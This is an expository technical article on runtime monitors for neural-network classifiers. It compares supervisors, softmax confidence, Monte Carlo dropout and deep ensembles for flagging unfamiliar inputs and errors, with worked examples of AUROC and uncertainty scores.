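# Supervisors versus Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles for flagging unfamiliar inputs to neural networks

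## Why a network needs a monitor, and the two ways to build one

A runtime monitor checks a neural network while it runs and can reject a prediction before anything acts on it. Engineers add monitors because a network returns an answer for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data, and the answer doesn't reliably show whether it is a guess. There are two main ways to build a monitor. The first is to add a supervisor, a separate component that scores each input, or the network's internal response to it, and rejects whatever looks unfamiliar. The second is to estimate the network's own uncertainty by making several predictions for the same input and measuring how much they differ. The usual techniques are Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with random parts switched off, and deep ensembles, which run several separately trained networks.

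### Classifiers and their training data

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might assign an image of a handwritten digit to one of ten numerals. A neural network computes its answer through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed non-linear function to it. The resulting numbers are called the network's activations. Training adjusts the weights, often millions of them, until the network's answers mostly match the correct labels on a set of examples.

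The last layer produces one raw score per class. The softmax function then turns these scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. A class k with raw score f_k receives

exp(f_k) / (exp(f_1) + exp(f_2) + … + exp(f_K))

where K is the number of classes. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 give softmax outputs of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiply the raw scores by ten and the first class gets 0.99995. It is tempting to read the largest output as the probability that the answer is right, a reading that Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, called erroneous. The outputs also have to add up to 1 over the listed classes, so an ordinary classifier has no way to answer "none of these". As Henriksson (2023), in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, pointed out, it still gives its most probable class for an input that belongs to no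 class at all.

The training examples come from particular cameras, particular streets, or the handwriting of particular people. Their statistical source is called the training distribution, and an input from any other source is out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar. Developers usually measure accuracy on held-back examples from the same source, so a score of 99% describes performance only on inputs from that source. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, discuss the "closed-world assumption" that training, testing and operation all draw on one distribution. They show how it can fail using the example of a traffic-sign detector in a European car. The car's designers did not plan for Chinese signs, and a rare European sign may have appeared in too few training images for the network to learn it. After a self-driving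 car crashed into an overturned truck, Weiss and Tonella (2021) wrote in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring* that the crash likely happened because the training data contained too few overturned trucks.

Training sets a network's weights using only the training examples. It doesn't directly constrain the network's outputs on inputs unlike those examples, and these outputs can be very confident. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and then gave it images of random noise. Its average confidence was 91% on the noise and 86% on the real digits it misclassified.

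*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that networks of ReLU units, a large family, become almost fully confident about almost any input once it is scaled up far enough. ReLU units pass positive sums on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A network of them divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and inside each region every raw class score is a straight-line function of the input. As almost any input is scaled up, it eventually enters one region and never leaves. From then on each class score changes at a constant rate, so the lead of the top class grows without limit and its softmax output approaches 1. The proof requires only the mild condition that no two classes have the same slopes within a region.

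The proof does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded and an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely. However, the noise experiment suggests that overconfidence can still occur within those bounds. Hein and colleagues also showed that a radial basis function network approaches equal confidence in every class far from its training data. The overconfidence they proved is therefore a property of the architecture, and more ordinary training will not remove it.

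### Network, monitor, fallback

In most proposals, a monitor computes an anomaly score s(x) for each input x to the network. The score is a number that is higher for more suspect inputs. The engineer sets a threshold t in advance. If s(x) is above t, the system discards the network's prediction and runs a fallback; otherwise, the rest of the system receives the prediction.

The right fallback depends on how much time there is. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) suggest that a car could turn on its warning lights and stop slowly, a diagnostic system could leave the image to a doctor, and a customer-facing service could ask the user for more information and try again. In *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019) proposed a fallback for cars called a "safe track", written without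 machine learning so that engineers can certify it by conventional means, which they cannot do for the network.

A monitor's position depends on the data it uses. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental runway detector for landing aircraft. Checks that need no prediction run before the network, so it doesn't have to process the inputs they reject. Another monitor runs after the network because it uses the network's internal values.

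One objection to monitors is that many are themselves neural networks, as opaque as the networks they check. Henriksson and colleagues called this a catch-22 and asked whether supervising one learned component with another makes a system any safer. They left the question open, but noted that safety engineers commonly rely on redundancy between independently built parts. On that reasoning, a monitor is most trustworthy when it fails on different inputs from the network, and whether it does has to be tested.

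### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction can be doubtful for two different reasons, which Weiss and Tonella illustrate with handwritten digits. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the data itself. For example, one image shows a shape that could be a 1 or a 4, and even a perfect model could not tell which the writer meant. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. Another image shows the Roman numeral IV, whose correct label is 4, but a network trained only on Arabic digits has no basis for giving that label. An ordinary digit on a slightly altered background also creates epistemic uncertainty if no such background appeared in training.

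Training images of Roman numerals would fix the second case, but only a more informative input, such as a sharper scan or the rest of the postcode, would help with the first. The two cases also test monitors differently. A supervisor that measures only how unusual an image looks could well accept the 1-or-4, because untidy digits are common in the training data. A softmax output split evenly between two classes would reveal the ambiguity.

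Textbooks usually define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data can reduce. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proved that this definition conflicts with the standard way of measuring it. Suppose that all training inputs come from region A, where labels are coin flips, and that one hidden bit decides the label in region B. More samples from A give no information about B, but a single sample from B reveals its label. The standard measure treats the uncertainty about B as entirely epistemic, while the textbook definition excludes it because more data from A cannot reduce it. Unfamiliar inputs often present the same problem. For example, training a network on another million Arabic digits would do little to help it classify a Roman IV.

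Researchers disagree about what to do with the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic". *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the field uses them for more concepts than two terms can cover. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) would keep them but require anyone who calls an uncertainty reducible to state what may change to reduce it. The example of the digit pictures is precise enough for choosing a monitor, as long as "more data" means more of the kind of data that is missing.

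### Measuring how well a monitor separates inputs

Suppose that a digit reader receives six images, three of them acceptable and three foreign, and that a monitor gives them these invented scores.

| Input | Status | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear 7 | acceptable | 0.05 |
| Clear 3 | acceptable | 0.10 |
| Letter B | foreign | 0.30 |
| Smudged 5 | acceptable | 0.40 |
| Roman IV | foreign | 0.70 |
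| Random noise | foreign | 0.90 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the monitor rejects the Roman IV and the noise and accepts the rest. Its true positive rate, the share of bad inputs that it rejects, is 2 out of 3. Its false alarm rate, the share of acceptable inputs that it rejects, is 0 out of 3. Many papers call this the false positive rate. If the threshold is lowered to 0.2, the monitor also rejects the letter B and the smudged 5, which raises the true positive rate to 3 out of 3 and the false alarm rate to 1 out of 3.

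Plotting the true positive rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad input scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Here, three bad inputs and three good ones make nine pairs. The noise and the Roman IV both outscore all three good inputs, and the letter B outscores all but the smudged 5. The bad input therefore scores higher in 8 of the 9 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. A monitor that scored at random would get 0.5 on average, and a perfect one would get 1.

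AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a badly inflated confidence can still make a useful monitor. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's noise experiment, the network's confidence was far too high on noise but usually even higher on real digits, and ranking images by confidence gave an AUROC of 0.90. The AUROC was 0.85 when characters from printed typefaces replaced the noise. However, AUROC does not account for how rare bad inputs are, and it summarises performance across all thresholds, while a working system uses only one.

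### Where the two approaches came from

Supervisors grew out of a practical concern about industrial neural networks. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994) examined how the reliability of a network's outputs varies with the novelty of its inputs, and tested a numerical measure of novelty on oil flow monitoring in pipelines. In *Combining Traditional and Neural-Based Techniques for Ink Feed Control*, Englund and Verikas (2007) studied a newspaper printing press. They found that a controller based on learned models beat a conventional integrating controller, which corrects according to accumulated error, as long as conditions stayed within the training region, but did worse outside it. They therefore combined the two in a system that compared the learned model's prediction of the printing process with the measured result and switched to the conventional controller when the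 error grew.

Cristofer Englund later worked with Henriksson, Berger and others to apply the idea to cars. The automotive safety standard ISO 26262 was an obstacle because it assumes that people can read the software. Source code review, for instance, reveals little about a network with many millions of weights. Henriksson later reported that, for the most dangerous class of hazard, about two-thirds of the standard's software techniques either do not apply to machine learning or would need adapting. A supervisor with a certified fallback offered a way around this problem. The 2019 paper set out common datasets and metrics for comparing supervisors, because earlier authors had mostly tested each one on a scenario of their own choosing.

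The other approach began in statistics. A Bayesian neural network replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution, so its predictions spread out where the training data don't determine the weights well. Computing those distributions exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size. Gal and Ghahramani found an easily computed approximation in dropout, a training technique that switches off neurons at random. Their method, Monte Carlo dropout, keeps dropout on at prediction time, runs the network repeatedly, and uses the spread of the answers to estimate uncertainty. They tested it on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, predicting values well beyond the end of the training data. Monte Carlo dropout gave a senseless value, as the ordinary network did, but with a wide margin of uncertainty where the ordinary network had been confident.

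*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposes a non-Bayesian method that trains several networks, five by default, from different random starting weights and combines their predictions. The paper reports uncertainty estimates at least as good as those from Monte Carlo dropout.

Both lines of work were intended for the same use. Gal and Ghahramani imagined a post office whose sorting machine passes uncertain zip codes to a person, which is effectively a monitor with a fallback.

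### What counts as a supervisor

Researchers have never agreed on a name for this task. Weiss and Tonella list "monitoring", "prediction validation", "input validation" and "misbehavior prediction" as terms others use for much the same thing. They call any component in this role a supervisor, including one that uses Monte Carlo dropout or a deep ensemble, so under their definition it makes no sense to contrast supervisors with Monte Carlo dropout.

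Softmax confidence is hard to classify. Henriksson and colleagues treat a threshold on it as a supervisor, while Weiss and Tonella list it with dropout and ensembles in a table of uncertainty techniques, giving "fast and simple" as its advantage and "misleading" as one of its disadvantages. Dario and colleagues divide the methods differently. They reserve out-of-distribution monitoring for methods that use only the input, and group softmax, activation and ensemble methods together as detectors of the network's own errors. They do this because an odd activation may come from an odd input or from the network's mishandling of a normal one, and the monitor cannot distinguish between the two.

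For an engineer with a finished network and limited computing power, the number of predictions needed per input is the more pressing difference. Here, a monitor is any component that scores a network's input or output while the network runs and can reject the prediction. A supervisor is a monitor added to a finished network that needs no repeated predictions. It uses either the input alone or the activations or outputs of one ordinary pass. Softmax confidence therefore counts as a supervisor, but Monte Carlo dropout does not because it repeats predictions, even though it can also work on a finished network trained with dropout.

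Dropout and ensembles give sampling-based uncertainty, which is the spread of several predictions for one input. This spread is only an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, and sometimes a poor one, though people often call it epistemic uncertainty. Young proved that under some forms of training, the disagreement within an ensemble shrinks to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays the same.

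## Deciding what the monitor must catch

Before choosing a monitor, an engineer has to decide whether it should catch unfamiliar inputs or any input that the network answers wrongly. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated these as two separate problems in 2016. The two kinds of input overlap but are not the same, as four pictures show. The network was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, frog and ship.

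| | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | An ordinary photo of a cat, labelled "cat" | An ordinary photo of a frog, labelled "ship" |
| **Unfamiliar** | The cat photo made four times brighter, still labelled "cat" | A picture of a dinosaur, which fits none of the ten classes |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs rejects everything in the bottom row, while a perfect detector of errors rejects everything in the right-hand column, so the two give different results for the frog and the brightened cat.

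The examples come from *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022), which calls inputs in the right-hand column out-of-model-scope.

The choice of what a monitor must catch can reverse a comparison between monitors. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compares softmax confidence with GradNorm, a score based on the network's gradients. It uses FPR95, the share of foreign images a monitor accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the good ones. On this measure, softmax confidence did 27.54% worse than GradNorm when every validation image counted as good, but 16.55% better when only correctly classified images did.

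### Judging monitors by the errors they catch

Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs x for which f(x) = Ω(x), where Ω(x) is the true answer. All other inputs are out-of-model-scope. The scope is specific to one network, so retraining changes it, while the training distribution stays the same whichever network the engineer trains on it.

Their first argument is that nobody can say exactly where unfamiliarity begins. They brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps and measured one network's accuracy, which fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. At the first step the images have clearly changed, but the network still gets four in five right. Any line between familiar and unfamiliar is a matter of judgement, whereas anyone with labelled images can count errors. They also point out that both kinds of disagreement do harm, since rejecting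 the bright cat makes the system less available for no benefit and accepting the misread frog lets a wrong answer through.

To test how much this matters in practice, Guérin and colleagues used three familiar datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, which is similar but has a hundred classes, and SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers. They paired each with nine unfamiliar datasets: three with new classes, three with brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three with images altered by attacks designed to fool the network. They tested each pairing on two network architectures, which made 54 scenarios.

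Even when the unfamiliar images came from classes absent from the training data, a simulated perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, given the true labels, caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. It missed more errors on altered and attacked images, where it also rejected many correct answers.

The 7% figure depends heavily on how many test images are foreign. Suppose a network misclassifies 5% of familiar images. On 1,000 familiar and 1,000 foreign images, it makes 1,050 errors, and the perfect detector catches 1,000 of them, or 95%. With only 10 foreign images among the 1,000 familiar ones, the network makes 60 errors and the detector catches 10, or 17%. A system that rarely receives foreign inputs would therefore gain much less from such a detector than the published tests suggest.

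Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors, two based on activations and four on the network's outputs. The rankings changed depending on whether the monitors had to catch errors or unfamiliar inputs. For example, Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the activations of the training data and rejects anything outside them, caught the largest share of errors but not of unfamiliar inputs.

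In their last experiment, Guérin and colleagues fitted the Outside-the-Box monitor only to training examples that the network classified correctly. Engineers usually fit a monitor to all the training data, but a few misclassified outliers can stretch the boxes a long way. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Leaving out the misclassified examples raised the average share of errors caught from 0.75 to 0.77. The share of rejections that were justified stayed at 0.68 to two decimal places, although a statistical test found a slight drop. The gain is small, but it was consistent across the 54 scenarios and takes almost no extra work. The experiment covered only Outside-the-Box, which needs no threshold.

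Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) independently reached the same conclusion in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They observed that the stated purpose of most papers on out-of-distribution detection is to catch the classifier's failures, but that these papers then test something else. When they scored monitors by how well they caught failures across many kinds of shift, plain softmax confidence performed best overall, ahead of more elaborate methods including Monte Carlo dropout with 50 runs per image.

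Jaeger and colleagues also identified a problem with comparing supervisors and dropout. A method that changes the classifier also changes which answers are wrong, so each method is tested on a different set of errors. A change that makes the classifier worse may add errors that are easy to detect, which raises the monitor's AUROC even though the system has got worse. They therefore score the classifier and the monitor together.

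### Reasons to reject unfamiliar inputs anyway

Much of this dispute disappears for foreign classes. Any answer the network gives for the dinosaur is wrong, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs never discards a correct answer by rejecting an image like it. The only errors it misses are ordinary mistakes on familiar images. Jaeger and colleagues accept this and propose leaving those mistakes out of the score when a test is meant to measure the response to new classes.

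Another problem is that engineers can count errors only on inputs they have already collected. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a component that must recognise stop signs on public streets in Germany. To meet its safety target, the component must miss fewer than 0.2% of signs without giving a warning. If it misses fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 representative test images, engineers can be 99.99% confident that it meets the target.

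However, the car might cross into France, or Germany might redesign its signs. The possible inputs outside the tested scope are infinite, and no test set can represent them. Kläs and colleagues therefore assume that the component always fails there. If p is the failure rate within the scope and q is the probability of being outside it, then

probability of an unsafe failure ≤ p(1 − q) + q

With q at 0.0005, p must be below about 0.0015 instead of 0.002. Under this bound, rejecting an out-of-scope input is a gain even if the network would have answered it correctly, because nobody could have shown beforehand that it would.

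A correct answer outside the tested conditions may also be luck. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) suggests that an input should not count as in-distribution if only one exact set of weights gives the required behaviour on it. On that view, a correct answer was luck if it disappears when the engineer retrains the network from a different random start, which is how the members of a deep ensemble are produced. The paper nevertheless calls "out-of-distribution detection" a misnomer, because it is often unclear which distribution to check against. It gives the example of an image containing an eagle, on which the model should still predict well even though no eagle appeared in the training data.

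### Operating conditions, unfamiliar data and model failure

The two positions apply to different inputs. Errors are the better target where the engineer has representative labelled data, but without such data it is safer to assume failure. Dario and colleagues make a similar division in their scheme, which gives a monitor three possible targets.

- **Violated operating conditions.** The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as clear daylight and a certain range of approach angles for a landing aircraft. Monitors for it check written rules, often using extra sensors, so engineers can verify and certify them.
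- **Unfamiliar data.** These inputs meet the operating conditions but differ from the training data.
- **Model failure.** These inputs resemble the training data, and the network still gets them wrong.

In Hodge and colleagues' traffic-sign example, a Chinese sign violates the operating conditions and a rare European sign is unfamiliar data. Their example of model failure is a sign the network did not learn because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score.

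Unfamiliar data can differ from the training data in two ways. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the right answers stay the same, as when a camera system trained on daytime images runs at night. In a semantic shift, the classes change, usually because a new one appears.

Dario and colleagues place the training distribution entirely inside the operating conditions, because developers are supposed to collect data that way. But in their runway experiment, about 36% of the original training images fell outside those conditions and had to be removed. They also place the network's scope inside the operating conditions. They acknowledge that a network can give correct outputs outside them, but disregard those cases because such inputs should never reach it.

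Their scheme groups dropout and ensembles with supervisors that read activations or outputs, so an engineer should judge all of these by the errors they catch. A supervisor that sees only the input is meant to catch something different, so the result of comparing it with dropout on a single test set depends as much on the mix of inputs in that set as on the monitors.

*Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) turns the targets into requirements that engineers can check separately. The monitor may accept an input only if it falls within the operating conditions and the network is certain about it. If the system is not meant for snow, the monitor must reject snowy images however confident the network is. The operating conditions must also be visible in the data. An image monitor is unlikely to tell Munich from another German city, so a rule about weather is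 more useful than a rule about location.

None of these targets is the same as danger. Lin and Dutta (2025) point out in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* that an unfamiliar input need not violate any safety property. They propose predicting the system's next movements and checking them against the safety rules. A wrong answer can also be harmless. In the stop-sign example, a missed sign counts as a safety failure, but a false detection does not.

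### Do out-of-distribution methods answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a more basic criticism in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that most monitors cannot detect unfamiliarity even when that is the agreed target. Their criticism applies mainly to monitors that use the activations or outputs of a classifier trained only on familiar classes. Unusual activations show that an input is far from the training data in the network's internal representation, and an uncertain output shows that the network does not clearly favor one of the classes it was trained on, but neither means that the input came from another distribution.

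A monitor that relies on the network's activations fails when the network never learned the features that distinguish an unfamiliar input from the training data. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network could separate the three training classes without learning how cats differ from dogs, and the dogs' activations almost entirely overlapped the cats'. A standard distance score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

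To estimate the best result that any activation-based monitor could achieve, they also trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on activations from both familiar and foreign images. A real monitor never has foreign images to train on. Even with the largest network they tested, the oracle had an error of over 5% on a difficult set of foreign classes. They call this error irreducible, which is a little strong, because a non-linear classifier might do better. More importantly, practical monitors did worse than the oracle, so the activations often held information about foreignness that a monitor could not find without examples of the foreign class.

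A monitor that relies on the network's outputs can reject familiar images and accept foreign ones. Many images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, show several objects, so more than one label could apply. The network is uncertain about these familiar images, and output-based scores separated them from foreign ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Foreign images can also produce confident answers. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified many dogs as trucks, with the same confidence as for real trucks. Across 14 larger networks and three foreign datasets, softmax confidence accepted an average of 66.5% of foreign images when it accepted 95% of familiar ones.

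Li and colleagues extend the argument to sampling. With unlimited familiar data, a Bayesian model becomes certain of its weights, so its epistemic uncertainty vanishes even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They tested a network in which only the last layer was Bayesian, and detection got worse as the training data grew. They did not test full deep ensembles, but their reasoning fits Young's proof about shrinking ensemble disagreement.

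Modelling the familiar data directly doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose that familiar and foreign inputs are numbers drawn from bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 and 2 respectively. A monitor with a perfect model of the familiar data rates −2 as suspect as 2, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A monitor that rates larger numbers as more suspect reaches 0.92, but the engineer can choose it only if they know which side the foreign inputs lie on.

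A classifier trained with an extra class for "anything else" can still miss unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Later work supports the criticism mainly for foreign classes that resemble the familiar ones. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) tested a distance score on eight datasets, each drawn from a single domain. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, the score missed 81.21% of images from unseen classes within the same domain, but only 1.09% of images from other domains.

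Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, ran a test similar to the oracle in 19 settings. A classifier that had seen foreign examples separated them with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. Monitors without such examples did worse, by amounts that varied widely. On a class of office memos, the monitors scored 0.91 to 0.94, compared with 0.985 for the classifier. On a class of newsgroup posts about Macintosh hardware, they scored 0.51 to 0.60, compared with 0.88.

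Balachandran also found that a faulty benchmark can make a monitor look as if it failed. One monitor scored 0.326 on the memos, worse than chance, because the "foreign" memos had been in the network's training data. Retraining the network without them raised the score to 0.911.

The critique therefore shows that these monitors are not guaranteed to detect foreign inputs, though many still detect most of them. The critique matters less to an engineer who wants to catch the network's errors. If an image shows both a desk and a lamp but the system needs one label, the network may well pick the wrong one, so its uncertainty is a good reason to send the image to a person.

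### Four kinds of troublesome input

Monitors that do well on one kind of difficult input can do badly on another, as Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) found in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*. They distinguish four kinds, using the probability P(c | x) that an input x truly belongs to class c. An ambiguous input has a positive probability for more than one class, and an invalid input has zero probability for every class. Corrupted and adversarial inputs keep the label of the image they were made from.

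| Kind | Right answer | Example for a digit reader | Test set used by Weiss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | More than one is possible | A shape that is partly 0 and partly 7 | Generated images that combine two classes |
| Corrupted | Same as the original | A 7 blurred by the camera | Published sets of realistically altered images |
| Invalid | None | A picture of a shoe | Clothing images for a digit reader, and digits for a clothing classifier |
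| Adversarial | Same as the original | A 7 with tiny changes calculated to fool this network | Images made with four known attacks |

Ambiguous images were the hardest to obtain. Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 MNIST test images with the most uncertain softmax outputs and found only 18 that might be truly ambiguous. Many of the others showed a clear digit despite the uncertain output. The team therefore generated ambiguous digits with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild images, by sampling points between two classes in its compressed representation. A classifier's top choice matched the assigned label for only 53% of these digits, but one of its top two choices matched for 98%. The team also included ambiguous images in the training data, so these inputs were difficult but not unfamiliar.

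The definition of out-of-model-scope assumes that every input has one true answer, so it doesn't handle ambiguous inputs well. If a digit could be a 0 or a 7, whether the network was "wrong" depends on which label someone recorded. Adversarial inputs are also hard to classify. Weiss and colleagues count them as out-of-distribution, while Dario and colleagues list them as a cause of errors within the training distribution, because the changes are too small for a person to see.

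The right fallback also depends on the kind of input. Weiss and colleagues imagine a system that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. If an unfamiliar implant appears in the image, a doctor can label it, and the developers can add it to the training data. If the image is familiar but too unclear for a definite diagnosis, the system can report probabilities so that the patient can decide about further tests. If the image isn't an ultrasound, the system should refuse to answer and raise an alert.

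## Building a monitor from repeated predictions: Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

A monitor based on repeated predictions uses either Monte Carlo dropout or a deep ensemble to produce several predictions for the same input, then reduces them to a single anomaly score. An engineer can choose the prediction method and the score separately. In published tests, the choice of score has mattered at least as much as the choice between dropout and ensembles.

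### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a common defence against overfitting, which happens when a network fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. For each training example, the training program sets every neuron's output in certain layers to zero with a fixed probability, the dropout rate. Normally the program turns dropout off after training and uses all the neurons. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on:

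1. Train the network with dropout in one or more layers.
2. For a new input, switch off a fresh random selection of neurons, run the network and keep its softmax outputs.
3. Repeat step 2 with the same input until there are T sets of outputs.
4. Average the T sets and predict the class with the highest average.
5. Compute an anomaly score from the T sets.

Monte Carlo dropout needs no further training if the network already contains dropout layers. However, the popular Keras library fixes dropout as on or off when the engineer builds the network, so Weiss and Tonella released Uncertainty Wizard, a tool that converts a finished Keras network for repeated prediction.

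Gal and Ghahramani demonstrated the method on 12 images of a handwritten 1, each rotated further than the last. They ran each image through a small network 100 times, with a dropout rate of 0.5. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For the images in the middle, the softmax output for a class could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on which neurons were off. A single pass could therefore have classified one of them as a 5 with high confidence. In their other experiments, they used 1,000 passes to draw smooth curves, but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate.

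The engineer also has to choose the dropout rate. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) describes a typical procedure, in which the researchers added dropout layers throughout an existing network and tried a grid of settings. Accuracy peaked at rates between 8% and 18%, and they chose 12.5%.

That search optimised only the classifier. Weiss and Tonella tested how the dropout rate affects the monitor by training ten networks at each rate from 0.1 to 0.9 on three image tasks. The rate made little difference to error detection until it became high. Detection began to decline at about 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and only above about 0.7 on handwritten digits. Weiss and Tonella recommend a rate of 0.2 to 0.3 and warn against raising it just to get more varied predictions.

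### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues give this recipe:

1. Create M networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights.
2. Train each one separately on the whole training set, shuffled differently each time.
3. Run a new input through all M networks.
4. Average their softmax outputs and predict the class with the highest average.
5. Compute an anomaly score from the M sets of outputs.

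The training loss should be a proper scoring rule, meaning that a network can get the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. The standard loss for classifiers qualifies. Each network's training data can also include slightly altered copies of the examples, with every pixel shifted by 1% of its range in the direction that increases the loss. This helped on handwritten digits. On photographed house numbers it helped a single network slightly, but the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew.

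Older kinds of ensemble train each member on a different random resample of the training data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their ensembles worse, and that different starting weights and a different order of examples produced enough variety among the members.

Averaging also improves the classifier. On ImageNet, a single network had an error rate of 22.2%, an ensemble of five had 19.1% and an ensemble of ten had 18.7%. An engineer who replaces a network with an ensemble therefore changes the predictions as well as the monitor. Jaeger and colleagues identified this as a problem because the two monitors no longer have the same errors to catch.

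### From several predictions to one score

Let p_m(k) be the softmax output for class k in prediction m, where M is the number of dropout passes or ensemble members. Let p̄(k) be the average of these outputs, and c the class with the highest average. Several scores use entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of probabilities is spread:

H(p) = −[p(1) ln p(1) + … + p(K) ln p(K)]

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes are equally likely.

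| Score | Formula | High when |
|---|---|---|
| Mean softmax (subtracted from 1) | 1 − p̄(c) | the chosen class has a low average output |
| Variation ratio | share of the M predictions whose top class is not c | the predictions vote for different classes |
| Predictive entropy | H(p̄) | the average is spread over several classes |
| Mutual information | H(p̄) − [H(p_1) + … + H(p_M)] / M | individual predictions are confident but different |

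Two predictions over two classes are enough to show how the scores differ.

| Predictions | 1 − mean softmax | Variation ratio | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.637 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0 | 0.056 | 0 |

In the first two rows the average is (0.5, 0.5), whose entropy is ln 2, or 0.693. In the first row each prediction also has an entropy of 0.693, so subtracting leaves a mutual information of 0. In the second row each prediction has an entropy of only 0.056, which leaves 0.637. (The variation ratio in the first row assumes that both ties go to the same class.)

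In the first row, the predictions are all similarly undecided, as one would hope for the digit that could be a 1 or a 4. In the second row, each prediction gives high confidence to a different answer. Researchers usually read the first pattern as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic. In both cases the chosen class is little better than a guess, so an engineer who wants to catch errors should reject both inputs. Predictive entropy flags both, while mutual information misses the first.

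For regression, where the network predicts a number such as a steering angle, the usual score is the predictive variance. With dropout, it is the variance of the T predictions plus a constant for noise in the data:

[y_1² + … + y_T²] / T − ȳ² + 1/τ

Here ȳ is the average prediction and τ is the assumed precision of the data. The constant is the same for every input, so a monitor can leave it out without changing which inputs look most suspect, as Weiss and Tonella note.

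In Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' ensembles, each network predicts both a value μ_m and a variance σ_m² for the noise around it. The combined variance is

[σ_1² + … + σ_M²] / M + [μ_1² + … + μ_M²] / M − μ̄²

where μ̄ is the average of the predicted values. Suppose two networks predict steering angles of 2° and 6°, each with a variance of 1. The average noise is 1 and the disagreement adds 4, for a total of 5. Weiss and Tonella describe the ensemble's uncertainty as the average of the predicted variances alone. That would give 1 here and miss the disagreement entirely.

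### Why agreement does not prove familiarity

The third row of the example could come from a clear picture of the first class or from an unfamiliar input that both predictions get wrong in the same way. If the input is unfamiliar, the monitor fails to flag it because every score in the table is close to zero.

All the networks in an ensemble can make the same mistake. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and tested it on letters. The networks agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1. Every network had learned from the same digits that a vertical stroke is a 1, so adding more networks would not have revealed the mistake. Different starting weights produce different answers only where the training data and the architecture allow more than one answer.

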